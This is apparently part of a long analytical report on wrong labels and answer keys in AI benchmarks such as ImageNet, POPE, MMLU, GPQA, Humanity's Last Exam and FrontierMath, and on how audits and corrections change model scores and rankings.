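| CounterAnimal | 13,334 | 1.95% | 4.76% | 2.4 | 293 | 2.2% |

The ImageNet rate differs from row to row because Volkov and colleagues calculated it from only the classes that appear in each test set. They conclude that errors reach these test sets at 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet rate. That wording is misleading, because the ImageNet rate here is how often the two models are wrong together, not the 12% of labels that are wrong. The estimated share of wrong labels in the six test sets is only 1.5% to 5.8%.

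Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds because they leave out every picture on which the two models disagree. The estimates are lower bounds only if the models are wrong together no more often on the new pictures than on ImageNet. This is doubtful for ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, and for ImageNet-A, whose makers chose pictures that an earlier model had got wrong. On such pictures, some of the conflicts are probably the models' mistakes.

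The estimate for ImageNetV2 has some independent support. Vasudevan and colleagues' panel reviewed 100 of their model's apparent mistakes on that test set and found that in 47, the model was right or the label was faulty.

### Wrong labels in COCO and POPE

Labels for object detection can be wrong in more ways, because a detector has to find every object and mark its position. If the annotators missed a person in the background, a detector that finds the person is marked wrong for a false alarm. COCO, a widely used set of everyday photographs, has outlines for 80 kinds of object, and many are missing or imprecise. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) corrected the outlines and rescored fifty detectors, and those that drew sharper outlines scored higher on the corrected version. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators marked every visible object, and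 the number of labelled objects rose substantially in crowded scenes such as bowls of fruit.

POPE, a test of whether models claim to see things that aren't there, takes its labels from COCO. It has six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" Three are about objects that COCO lists for the photograph and three about objects that it doesn't. POPE has three versions, which differ in how its makers chose the unlisted objects.

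Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people check every question. Among questions labelled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, one "motorcycle" was really a scooter. Among questions labelled "no", only 1.7% had the wrong answer. In those cases, COCO's annotators had overlooked something small or partly hidden. Another 4.3% were ambiguous because COCO's labels are inconsistent about, for example, whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear". Overall, about 15% of the questions were faulty. A separate audit in *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) found that nearly 10% were.

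Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. The table gives each model's F1 score, averaged over the three versions.

| Model | F1, original | Rank | F1, corrected | Rank | Share of "yes" answers on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 | 54.0% |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% | 2 | 94.1% | 3 | 45.5% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 | 46.0% |
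| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 | 43.7% |

InternVL2.5-26B, which fell from first to tenth, had answered "yes" more often than the other three. The errors were mostly false "yes" labels, so models that readily answered "yes" gained points, while models that correctly answered "no" lost them. Ovis2-4B missed 206 of 1,500 objects according to the original labels, but only 56 of about 1,180 according to the corrected ones. The top ten models had originally been within 1.3 points of each other, so even a modest bias could reorder them.

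The wrong labels also hid mistakes that POPE was designed to catch. In the version that picks absent objects at random, correcting the labels roughly doubled the number of false positives counted for most models. Ovis2-4B's count rose from 24 to 49, and InternVL2.5-26B's from 60 to 111.

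## How many answer keys are wrong in common tests of language models?

About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU have some fault, but only 1.4% have a plainly wrong answer key. Published rates for other language tests range from about 3.5% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to more than 40% for two tests of translating English into logic.

### Names and logic formulas

CoNLL-2003 is a collection of news text in which annotators marked the names of people, places and organisations, which a program then has to find and classify. In one sentence the annotators labelled Japan as a location and China as a person. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) reports that 186 test sentences (5.38%) contain at least one label error. That count comes from CoNLL++, an earlier corrected version of the dataset which, according to the paper, fixed practically every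 error in the test set.

Rücker and Akbik (2023), in *CleanCoNLL*, relabelled the English corpus and changed 7.0% of its labels. They also linked the names to the things they refer to, as an extra check on consistency. The best systems reached an F1 score of 97.1% on the new labels. The share of these systems' apparent errors that were actually correct answers fell from 47% with the old labels to 6% with the new ones. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024), in *CoNLL#*, then reviewed the earlier corrections and released another version of the test set.

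*Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* estimates that about 8% of the corrections in another revised version, which relied mostly on algorithms, were themselves wrong.

Error rates are higher in two logic datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, which test whether a model can translate English sentences into first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every dog is a mammal". For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), people checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS and found errors in about 42% of each sample. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading models by 11 to 23 points. A formula has many parts that an annotator can get wrong, which probably explains some of the difference from CoNLL-2003.

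### MMLU-Redux

MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions with four options each. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions from freely available online sources and left little record of how they checked them. To measure the errors, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 experts rechecked all 5,700. The rechecked set is called MMLU-Redux.

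Each reviewer checked, in order, whether the question was clear and complete, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option answered the question, and whether the key gave that option. The first check that failed determined the type of fault. Reviewers searched the web for the question's original source but could overrule its answer. If they found no source, they looked for evidence in textbooks or on official websites. If they were still unsure, they marked the question as needing an expert.

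Extrapolating to the whole test gives an error rate of 6.49%, made up of unclear questions (2.47%), questions with several right answers (1.54%), wrong keys (1.42%), questions with no right answer (0.62%) and unclear options (0.44%). One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. The key to a formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and the equivalent F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong.

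Three annotators independently reviewed five of the subjects with the most errors. Their agreement on whether a question was faulty ranged from a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 in human sexuality to 1.0 in formal logic.

#### Virology and the rest of the test

The most quoted figure from MMLU-Redux is that 57 of the 100 virology questions are faulty. Of these, 33 have a wrong key, often for an easy question such as what a pandemic is. Gema and colleagues suspect that the errors arose when a script extracted the questions from a virology textbook.

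Virology makes up only 1.2% of MMLU, however. The table scales each subject's sample up to its full size.

| Subject | Questions in MMLU | Faulty, per 100 checked | Wrong key, per 100 checked | Estimated faulty questions | Share of all faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | 2 | 276 | 30% |
| Virology | 166 | 57 | 33 | 95 | 10% |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 10 | 0 | 78 | 9% |
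| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | 3 | 42 | 5% |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | 21 | 25 | 3% |
| All 57 subjects | 14,042 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 912 | 100% |

Without virology, the overall rate would fall only from 6.5% to 5.9%. Nine subjects had no faults in their samples. Professional law affects the overall rate far more than virology because it has so many questions, and its own rate is uncertain. Its sample of 100 had 18 faults, so the true rate could be from about 11% to 26%. That uncertainty alone could move the overall rate by 0.8 points either way.

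Virology accounts for more than a quarter of MMLU's wrong keys. In law, 11 of the 18 faulty questions instead have more than one right option, and MMLU's law questions often assume American law without naming the jurisdiction.

#### Scores and ranks on the sound questions

Gema and colleagues compared ten leading models' scores on all the questions with their scores on only the questions without errors. In virology, the scores rose from 55–60% to 86–93%. In college chemistry, they rose from 53–65% to 64–76%. In professional law, no model gained more than 8 points, and some lost up to 5.

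Their evidence that the ranking changes is weaker. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th in virology to joint first, but it was 16th among all the models on HELM, a public leaderboard, and joint first among the ten models in the comparison. Among those ten it had been eighth. Only 43 of the virology questions are sound, and the models in joint first place got one more of them right than the models in joint fifth.

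Some pairs of scores cannot come from the same set of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 91% on all 100 human sexuality questions but 43% on the 83 sound ones. Even if it matched the key on all 17 faulty questions, it would have needed to match it on 74 of the 83 sound ones, or 89%, to score 91% overall.

*From Small to Large* (2026) offers a fairer comparison of twelve models on medical questions. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the keys of 612 questions without seeing the tested models' answers, and flagged 125 as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to another answer. Because 552 of the 612 were questions that all twelve models had missed or that the four best disagreed on, the flagged share of 20% can't be taken as the rate for the whole test. Dropping the flagged questions raised every score by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that one of two tied DeepSeek models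 moved ahead of the other. But if Claude shares some of the tested models' misconceptions, it will have flagged some correct keys, and dropping those questions would raise all the scores.

Gema and colleagues also looked for signs that models had memorised MMLU. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence of contamination. A simpler explanation is that models can pick the key's answer without having seen the question, because most of the faulty questions in these two subjects have several right answers and the key gives one of them.

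Almost half of MMLU's faults are unclear wording, which can also affect rankings. *BenchMarker* (2026) checked samples from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Dropping the badly written questions changed the order of models more than dropping questions at random did. Dropping questions that were available online had no such effect.

### Platinum benchmarks

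By early 2025, many developers had stopped reporting scores on older tests such as GSM8K because they assumed the remaining errors came from flaws in the benchmarks. To check this, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT revised all or part of fifteen benchmarks for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question on which at least one model was marked wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed badly written questions, then tested 24 models.

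The table shows six of the fifteen benchmarks. The last three columns are averages over the models.

| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Answer corrected | Errors before | Errors after | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| MMLU high school maths | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
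| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Most of the repairs were to questions rather than answer keys. One GSM8K problem describes ten stalls of cows at first and twenty later. SQuAD 2.0 includes some questions that are meant to be unanswerable from the passage, and a worker wrote "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by changing "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

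In GSM8K, 27 of the 300 questions (9%) needed repair, although the paper's text gives 5%. The best published score at the time was 96.8%, above the ceiling of about 91% that a 9% noise rate would suggest. The average model lost only about five points on the 27 faulty questions, so it matched the key on most of them. This was probably because it inferred the intended meaning or because the answers were in its training data. A noise rate that includes poorly worded questions therefore makes the ceiling look too low.

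Faulty questions probably caused a larger share of the apparent errors for the strongest models. OpenAI's o1 at its high setting made two mistakes on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions. If it had lost the average five points on the faulty ones, they would account for about 70% of its apparent errors. On MMLU's high school maths, by contrast, nearly all errors were real, and Llama 3.3 70B made 44 of them, while o1 made one.

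#### The mistakes that were left

The remaining errors were real mistakes by the models, and some were surprisingly basic. In one Winograd question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events happened second, three models chose the first event more than 85% of the time.

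Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. In a problem about 4,422 students and buses with 6 seats, the answer is exactly 737, but the model added a bus on the grounds that a fraction of a bus is impossible. It made this mistake about 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

All of these models date from January 2025 or earlier, but at least one newer model still makes mistakes on GSM8K. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro regularly misses one of its questions, an apparently accidental trick question that people also get wrong.

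The revision also missed some faults because it skipped every question on which all the models agreed with the key. Truong and colleagues later found more invalid questions in GSM8K and MMLU's high school maths. In their wider audit, a common fault was that the key treated depreciation or percentage growth as linear.

The MIT team reviewed the same 100 high school maths questions as Gema and colleagues, and the two groups agreed on 99. The MIT team said that a reviewer for MMLU-Redux had replaced the correct answer to the other question with a wrong one.

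### A test that seems stuck at 92%

The best score on MMLU rose from 48.9% at its release in 2020 to 92.3% by early 2025. According to *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the leading models had already reached a ceiling caused by unanswerable questions and wrong answer keys. The error rate from MMLU-Redux can be used to estimate how much of the remaining 7.7% these questions explain.

About 65 of every 1,000 MMLU questions are faulty. A model that scores 92.3% misses 77 of every 1,000. The number of real mistakes among them depends on how often the model matches the answer key on the faulty questions.

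| Faulty questions where the model matches the key | Points lost on faulty questions | Real mistakes | Score after halving the real mistakes | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 12 | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| One third | 43 | 34 | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Two thirds | 22 | 55 | 95.1% | 97.8% |

If the model never matches a faulty key, scores can barely rise. A new model that makes half as many mistakes scores only 0.6 points higher, and a perfect one scores 1.2 points higher. Developers comparing these scores would think progress had stopped.

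MMLU is probably not that bad. In virology, the ten models matched the key on roughly 28% to 40% of the faulty questions, if their two sets of scores describe the same answers. The rate is probably higher across MMLU, because wrong keys make up less than a quarter of its faults, compared with more than half in virology. A capable model is much more likely to match the key when a question is vague or has two right answers than when the key is wrong. The most likely result therefore seems to be between the table's last two rows. In that case, faulty questions account for 22 to 43 of the model's 77 missing points, and its own mistakes account for the rest.

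### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, compared with four in MMLU. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025) describes how experts and annotators reviewed the questions in several rounds, using language models to help look for errors. Gema and colleagues nevertheless report that some of MMLU's errors remain in MMLU-Pro.

*MMLU-ProX* (2025), a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, also removed or merged duplicate questions and corrected options that did not fit the question. Four specialists spent a total of about 20 hours on problems such as run-on words and wrong hyphens. That is about six seconds per question, enough to spot a typing error but not to check an answer.

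The top score on Mercor's *MMLU-Pro* leaderboard is 92.0%. These repairs don't establish what share of the whole test has wrong keys, so they can't show whether the remaining 8% comes mainly from wrong keys or from the model's real mistakes.

### GPQA

More care went into GPQA's answers than into those of most benchmarks. Experts were paid almost $100 an hour to write hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and two other experts in the same field tried to answer each one. According to a post on an NYU website by one of GPQA's creators, these validators chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the validator's comments described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74%, so up to 26% of the questions could be faulty.

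Developers mostly report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question could be included only if two validators had answered it correctly, or if one had and another had made a clear mistake. A faulty question could still get through if a validator picked the expected answer for the wrong reason. The post therefore gives a range of 74% to 100% for the share of sound questions in GPQA Diamond, with a guess that the true share is near the top.

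An expert can choose the expected answer even when a question is flawed. The wording of one GPQA physics question confuses a quantum state with an operation on the state, and one of the formulas in the expected answer has a wrong coefficient. A physicist could still identify that answer because it was the only one that met certain basic conditions.

Outside checks support the post's guess. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts validate the 198 questions, and the experts marked 7 (3.5%) as unreliable. Land and Bikel used a statistical method to find questions on which stronger models are less likely to choose the key's answer, and it flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they analysed. They treated all the keys as correct, since non-experts couldn't judge them, and suggested that the stronger models had chosen a convincing wrong option. But a wrong key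 would produce the same pattern. One flagged question asks which mistakes most often cause hard-to-spot errors in genomics, and experts could reasonably disagree about the answer.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a self-published audit by an independent researcher, reports a much higher rate of defective questions in GPQA Diamond, at least 26%. If all of those questions had wrong answer keys that models couldn't predict, no model should score much above 74%, but the best now score above 95%. Either most of the defects don't change the answer, or the models have learned the wrong keys. The audit's summary also gives two different error rates, 47% and 58%, for Humanity's Last Exam, the other test it covers, so its figures deserve little weight.

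GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, 96.3%. It missed about 7 of the 198 questions, the same number that the experts in *FindTheFlaws* marked as unreliable. We can't tell whether they are the same questions without seeing the model's individual answers. Vals AI has stopped adding new models to its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard, where the best score is 95.45%, because it considers the test saturated. As the NYU post points out, once a model's score exceeds the share of sound questions, further gains come largely from predicting the question writers' mistakes.

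## Why do the hardest benchmarks have so many wrong answers?

Hard benchmarks tend to have more wrong answers than easy ones. An expert may need hours or days to check a hard answer, so builders check less thoroughly. Many builders also keep only the questions that current models get wrong, and a good model is often marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong. GPQA Diamond, whose makers had two further experts attempt every question, has few errors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics.

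### The cost of checking an answer

Most adults could check a GSM8K answer in a minute or two, but a FrontierMath problem typically takes a specialist hours or even days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). More than 60 mathematicians helped develop the problems, and experts reviewed each for mistakes and ambiguity. Epoch AI then ran second reviews on a random sample and found that about 1 problem in 20 needed a correction.

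A reviewer who follows the author's solution step by step can easily miss the author's mistake, and solving the problem independently may take as long as it took the author. It is also hard to spot an error from the answer alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that several models answered 281718171540 to one public sample problem, which was correct for the problem as worded, but the wording was mistaken.

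A benchmark problem can go unchecked even after it is made public. The first public FrontierMath sample, about a number theory conjecture by Emil Artin, contained a formula that made no sense. A reader was apparently the first to tell the benchmark's makers, as described in the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The problem's author confirmed the mistake.

### What a failure screen keeps

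When models score above 90% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them well, so researchers build a harder one. They often use a failure screen, which keeps only the items existing models get wrong.

Suppose people write 1,000 questions and give 50 of them a wrong answer key. A screen then removes the questions where models' answers match the key. If models correctly answer 70% of the 950 sound questions, the screen keeps the other 285. If it also keeps all 50 questions with wrong keys, the benchmark has 335 questions and 15% of its keys are wrong, up from 5%. If better models answer 90% of the sound questions, only 95 of those remain and the error rate is 34%, even though the question writers were equally careful.

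Guo expresses this as a formula:

error rate after screening = e × c / f

Here e is the error rate before screening, c is the share of mislabelled items that pass the screen, and f is the share of all items that pass. In the example with the weaker models, the error rate after screening is 5% × 100% / 33.5%, or about 15%.

### The images that 66 models missed

Guo tried failure screens on ImageNet's validation photographs, taking the ReImageNet labels as the truth. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of the photographs, excluding the 2% on which annotators were unsure and treating duplicate classes as equivalent. The strictest screen kept a photograph only if none of 66 models trained on ImageNet's labels gave the original label.

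Of the 50,000 photographs, 1,892 passed. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% had a wrong label. The table shows these figures, with the counts in the third column calculated from Guo's percentages.

| | Photographs with a decision | Passed the screen | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong original label | 5,410 | about 1,120 | 20.7% |
| Right original label | 43,502 | about 715 | 1.6% |
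| All | 48,912 | 1,833 | 3.75% |

The formula gives 11.1% × 20.7% / 3.75%, or 61%. A photograph with a wrong label was more than 12 times as likely to pass as one with a correct label.

The screen removed almost four fifths of the wrong labels, because at least one of the 66 models predicted the same wrong label in each case. A screen built from models trained without ImageNet's labels might keep even more of the errors.

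Only 204 of the photographs that passed, or 11%, had a single labelled object and a correct label that no model predicted. Those are the hard images that a benchmark builder wants. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects, so a model may have named a different object.

Milder screens produce lower error rates. When Guo screened photographs with a single ResNet-50, a quarter passed, and 28% of those had a wrong label. Each time the share that passed halved, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.3 if Guo had added models, or about 1.5 if Guo had required one model to fail on more crops of the same photograph.

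#### Cleaner collections

A screen can greatly increase the share of wrong labels even if the original labels are good. It multiplies the odds that a label is wrong (the number of wrong labels for each right one) by the ratio between the two pass rates above, 20.7% and 1.6%. The next table applies this rule to different starting error rates.

| Error rate before screening | After, if wrong labels pass twice as often | After, if 5 times as often | After, if 12 times as often |
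|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 20.8% | 38.7% |
| 11.1% | 20.0% | 38.4% | 60.0% |

A team that gets 98% of its labels right could therefore publish a benchmark with a fifth of its labels wrong. The ratio of 12 comes from a very strict screen. When the screen required a single model to fail on eight different crops, the typical ratio was 5.8.

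### Tests with other models and datasets

Guo fitted a curve to the results from the 66 models. The curve predicts a screen's error rate from the share of photographs that pass it and the error rate of the whole collection. Guo then tested it on models not used in the fit. The predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for 213 screens built from 22 models that match images with text, and by the same amount for 181 screens built from 14 models with much larger training sets. Assuming that screening changes nothing, or that every wrong label passes, would have given predictions that were off by 29 points or more.

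All of these screens used the same ImageNet photographs, so the close fit is weak evidence about other collections. On ImageNetV2, all 66 models missed the same 726 images. People who had independently relabelled that set found wrong labels on 67% of those images, while the curve predicted 46%.

CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern more strongly. Only 0.8% of its test labels disagree with the most common human judgment, but Guo's strictest screens selected between 13 and 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one case). Guo's likely explanation is that the models hardly ever miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, like the better models in the example of the 1,000 questions. The best model disagreed with 0.8% of the labels in total.

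Guo also looked at VQA v2, a set of questions about photographs that ten people answered independently. The benchmark uses the most common answer as the official one, but for 19% of the questions, fewer than half of the ten people gave that answer. Among questions that six vision-language models all missed, the share was 66%. This suggests that selecting questions models get wrong also picks out ambiguous questions, though disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the official answer is wrong.

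### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-Hard's makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong. Guo's figure is 32%, but it covers only the images from ImageNet, which make up about half of the benchmark. The two estimates may use different definitions of an error, since the makers didn't describe how they inspected the labels.

The rest of ImageNet-Hard comes mainly from sketches and from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. Guo asked one volunteer to judge 200 of these images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 and judged the label wrong on 41% of them. The volunteer also accepted 4 of 14 wrong labels that Guo had planted as a check, so the real share may be higher. But ObjectNet's labels record which object the photographer picked up, so some labels the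 volunteer rejected may be right even though the object is unrecognisable in the photograph. Guo estimates that 36% of the whole benchmark's labels are wrong, or 44% after allowing for the volunteer's misses.

ImageNet-A was also built by selecting for model failures, in this case web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong on all ten crops. Even so, it doesn't seem to have more label errors than ImageNet. Guo's volunteer judged 140 of the photographs and found 10% mislabeled, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. Another 60 were too unclear to judge, so the estimate is rough.

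The first difference is that the screen for ImageNet-A had the model choose among the dataset's 200 classes instead of all 1,000. Guo applied a simplified version of this rule to the 10,000 ImageNet photographs from the same classes. Only 2.3% passed, and 24% of those had wrong labels, compared with the 60% predicted from the curve. With all 1,000 classes to choose from, 6.9% passed and 28% of those had wrong labels, which is close to the curve. Restricting the choice made the screen look three times as strict, but it did not raise the share of wrong labels among the photographs that passed.

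The increase is still large, from 6.5%, the error rate for those 200 classes, to 24%. The released benchmark probably avoided it because people then picked out clear photographs of a single object. AdVQA, a set of visual questions that had fooled models, supports this explanation. Its builders removed questions that annotators considered invalid, and it has a smaller share of disputed answers than VQA v2 (10.5% against 19.2%).

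Human checking leaves a hard benchmark much smaller but still difficult. Guo took 5,735 ImageNet photographs that at least 50 of 66 models had misclassified and kept only the 444 for which two separate relabellings agreed that the labelled class was the only one present. A different group of 36 models scored 22% on all 5,735 photographs and 44% on the 444.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Both causes affected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Question writers first had to confirm that leading models got their questions wrong. Reviewers then rated the questions, but did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if this would take more than five minutes. A second round selected the best questions, and after publication the organisers collected error reports through a bounty scheme.

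Spending five minutes on each of 2,500 questions takes about 210 hours, while spending four hours on each would have taken 10,000. The model check also favoured careless writers, because a question with a wrong answer would usually pass, while a sound one would pass only if it was hard.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own software and a team of experts. It concluded that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (give or take 3.7 points). One question is about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002 as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the reference answer is oganesson. But researchers have only ever made a handful of oganesson atoms, and predictions suggest that it would be a solid. Papers that list the noble gases found on Earth don't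 include it.

Another question asks how soon a pharmacist must use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert both read the American pharmacy standard to mean that the one-hour limit applies to vials and that the pharmacist must use an ampoule immediately. The reference answer may have come from a misleading slide in an online presentation.

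The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers and argued that this is normal for benchmarks at this level. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if they counted a question as disputed whenever a single reviewer objected. The gap between the two audits therefore seems to come largely from how many objections it takes to reject an answer. Even 18% is almost three times the share of faulty questions in MMLU.

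#### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* is a larger audit by researchers at Alibaba, including the team behind its Qwen models. In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question and answer, and several leading models made eight attempts at each question. The researchers' own experts then decided which questions were sound and kept 668 of the 2,500 unchanged.

In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are "uncertain" because the reviewers couldn't settle them with the expertise and evidence they had. Questions outside mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science were often in this group because their answers are harder to verify objectively.

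Only about a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam seem to have a faulty wording or answer, as the eight models' gain of 7 to 10 points suggested earlier. The audit's figure of 73% also includes faults in the worked explanation, which make up more than half of its 19 categories and don't affect a model's score.

The researchers used models' answers to help decide which questions to doubt, and some of the repairs also came from models. Where experts were unsure, the revised answers may therefore lean towards the answers that current models give, which would inflate scores slightly.

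These errors don't fully explain why models score so low. The best score that Epoch AI lists for the exam is 55%. If a quarter of the questions are faulty and a model never matches the answer key on those, it could still score 75%.

### FrontierMath before and after its audit

FrontierMath originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4, the hardest. Besiroglu and colleagues describe checks for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and resistance to guessing, but no rule for dropping problems that a model had solved. The benchmark's errors therefore probably come mainly from how much work it takes to check the answers.

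Epoch AI long thought that few FrontierMath problems had errors. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives an original error-rate estimate of 7%, puts known uncorrected errors at 2%, and assumes 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then thoroughly reviewed the problems.

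The corrected version of FrontierMath came out on 12 June 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. Together, these changes affected 147 of the 350 problems (42%) and left 338 in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical".

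The estimate from the second reviews was far too low, even though it came from a random sample. Mathematicians who have only a few hours for a problem can miss a small slip in a long calculation. By 2026 models could solve many of these problems, so a reviewer could easily compare the answer key with a full independent solution. That probably explains much of the difference, though Epoch AI may also have applied a stricter standard in 2026.

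Three models have published scores from before and after the correction.

| Model | Problems | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Tiers 1–3 | 29% | 55% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | Tier 4 | 17% | 32% |

The earlier GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The earlier GPT-5.2 score is also an Epoch AI result, published in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The later scores come from Epoch AI's model pages, including *GPT-5.2*, where the 55% appears to be for Tiers 1 to 3. The test settings may also have differed somewhat between the two versions.

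Tier 4 is so small that its score changes amount to a few problems. GPT-5 Pro went from 6 correct out of 48 to about 8 out of 41. Epoch AI had already found one of the additional correct answers in January 2026, when it discovered that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2.

The change for GPT-5 is too large to be chance. It solved about 85 of 290 problems before the correction and about 157 of 285 afterwards. If its results on the unchanged problems stayed the same, the 72 additional solutions must all be to corrected problems, so it solved well over half of those. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so it could probably already solve those problems when Epoch AI was publishing scores below 30%.

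### What this does to claims about a limit

In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3, repeating the test 32 times to estimate what share models could ever solve with repeated attempts. The model solved 29% in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Each doubling of the runs added less than the one before, so Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would never solve more than 50%.

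Epoch AI then pooled every run by every model it had tested. Together, the models had solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI guessed that their combined limit was below 70%. After setting aside 10% for faulty problems, it concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was likely out of reach for current models.

GPT-5 now scores 55% on the corrected problems, above the limit Epoch AI had estimated for any number of attempts. As a check, Epoch AI had given GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and it never succeeded. Those failures could mean either that the problems were too hard or that their answer keys were wrong, since more attempts can't help when the key is wrong.

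The counts suggest that wrong answer keys were the main reason so many problems went unsolved. In October 2025, no run had solved 125 of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and the audit later corrected or removed 128 problems from those tiers. Epoch AI hasn't published how much the two groups overlap. They can't be identical, since models probably matched the key on some problems with harmless faults. But if 43% of the problems were faulty and models had solved 57%, very few were both sound and unsolved.

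Epoch AI's estimate of the limit was a reasonable prediction of scores on the old benchmark. A model that solved every sound problem and never matched a faulty answer key would have scored about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1 to 3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, so it may already have been solving almost nine in ten of the sound problems. Epoch AI had also projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026, which was probably impossible with the old answer keys. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version.

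Wrong answer keys lower weak models' scores only slightly, so they probably don't explain why the earliest FrontierMath scores were so low. In November 2024, each of the six leading models that Epoch AI tested solved less than 2% of the problems. If they correctly solved problems with wrong keys at the same rate as the others, their true scores were under 4%.

Tier 4 had a similar apparent limit. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4, models had solved 20 of the tier's 48 private problems (42%) across all runs. The audit corrected or removed 19 of all 50 problems, so at least 29 of the 48 were sound. Models may have solved up to about two thirds of those. Fable 5 later scored 88% on the corrected tier, and the best score Epoch AI lists is now 100%.

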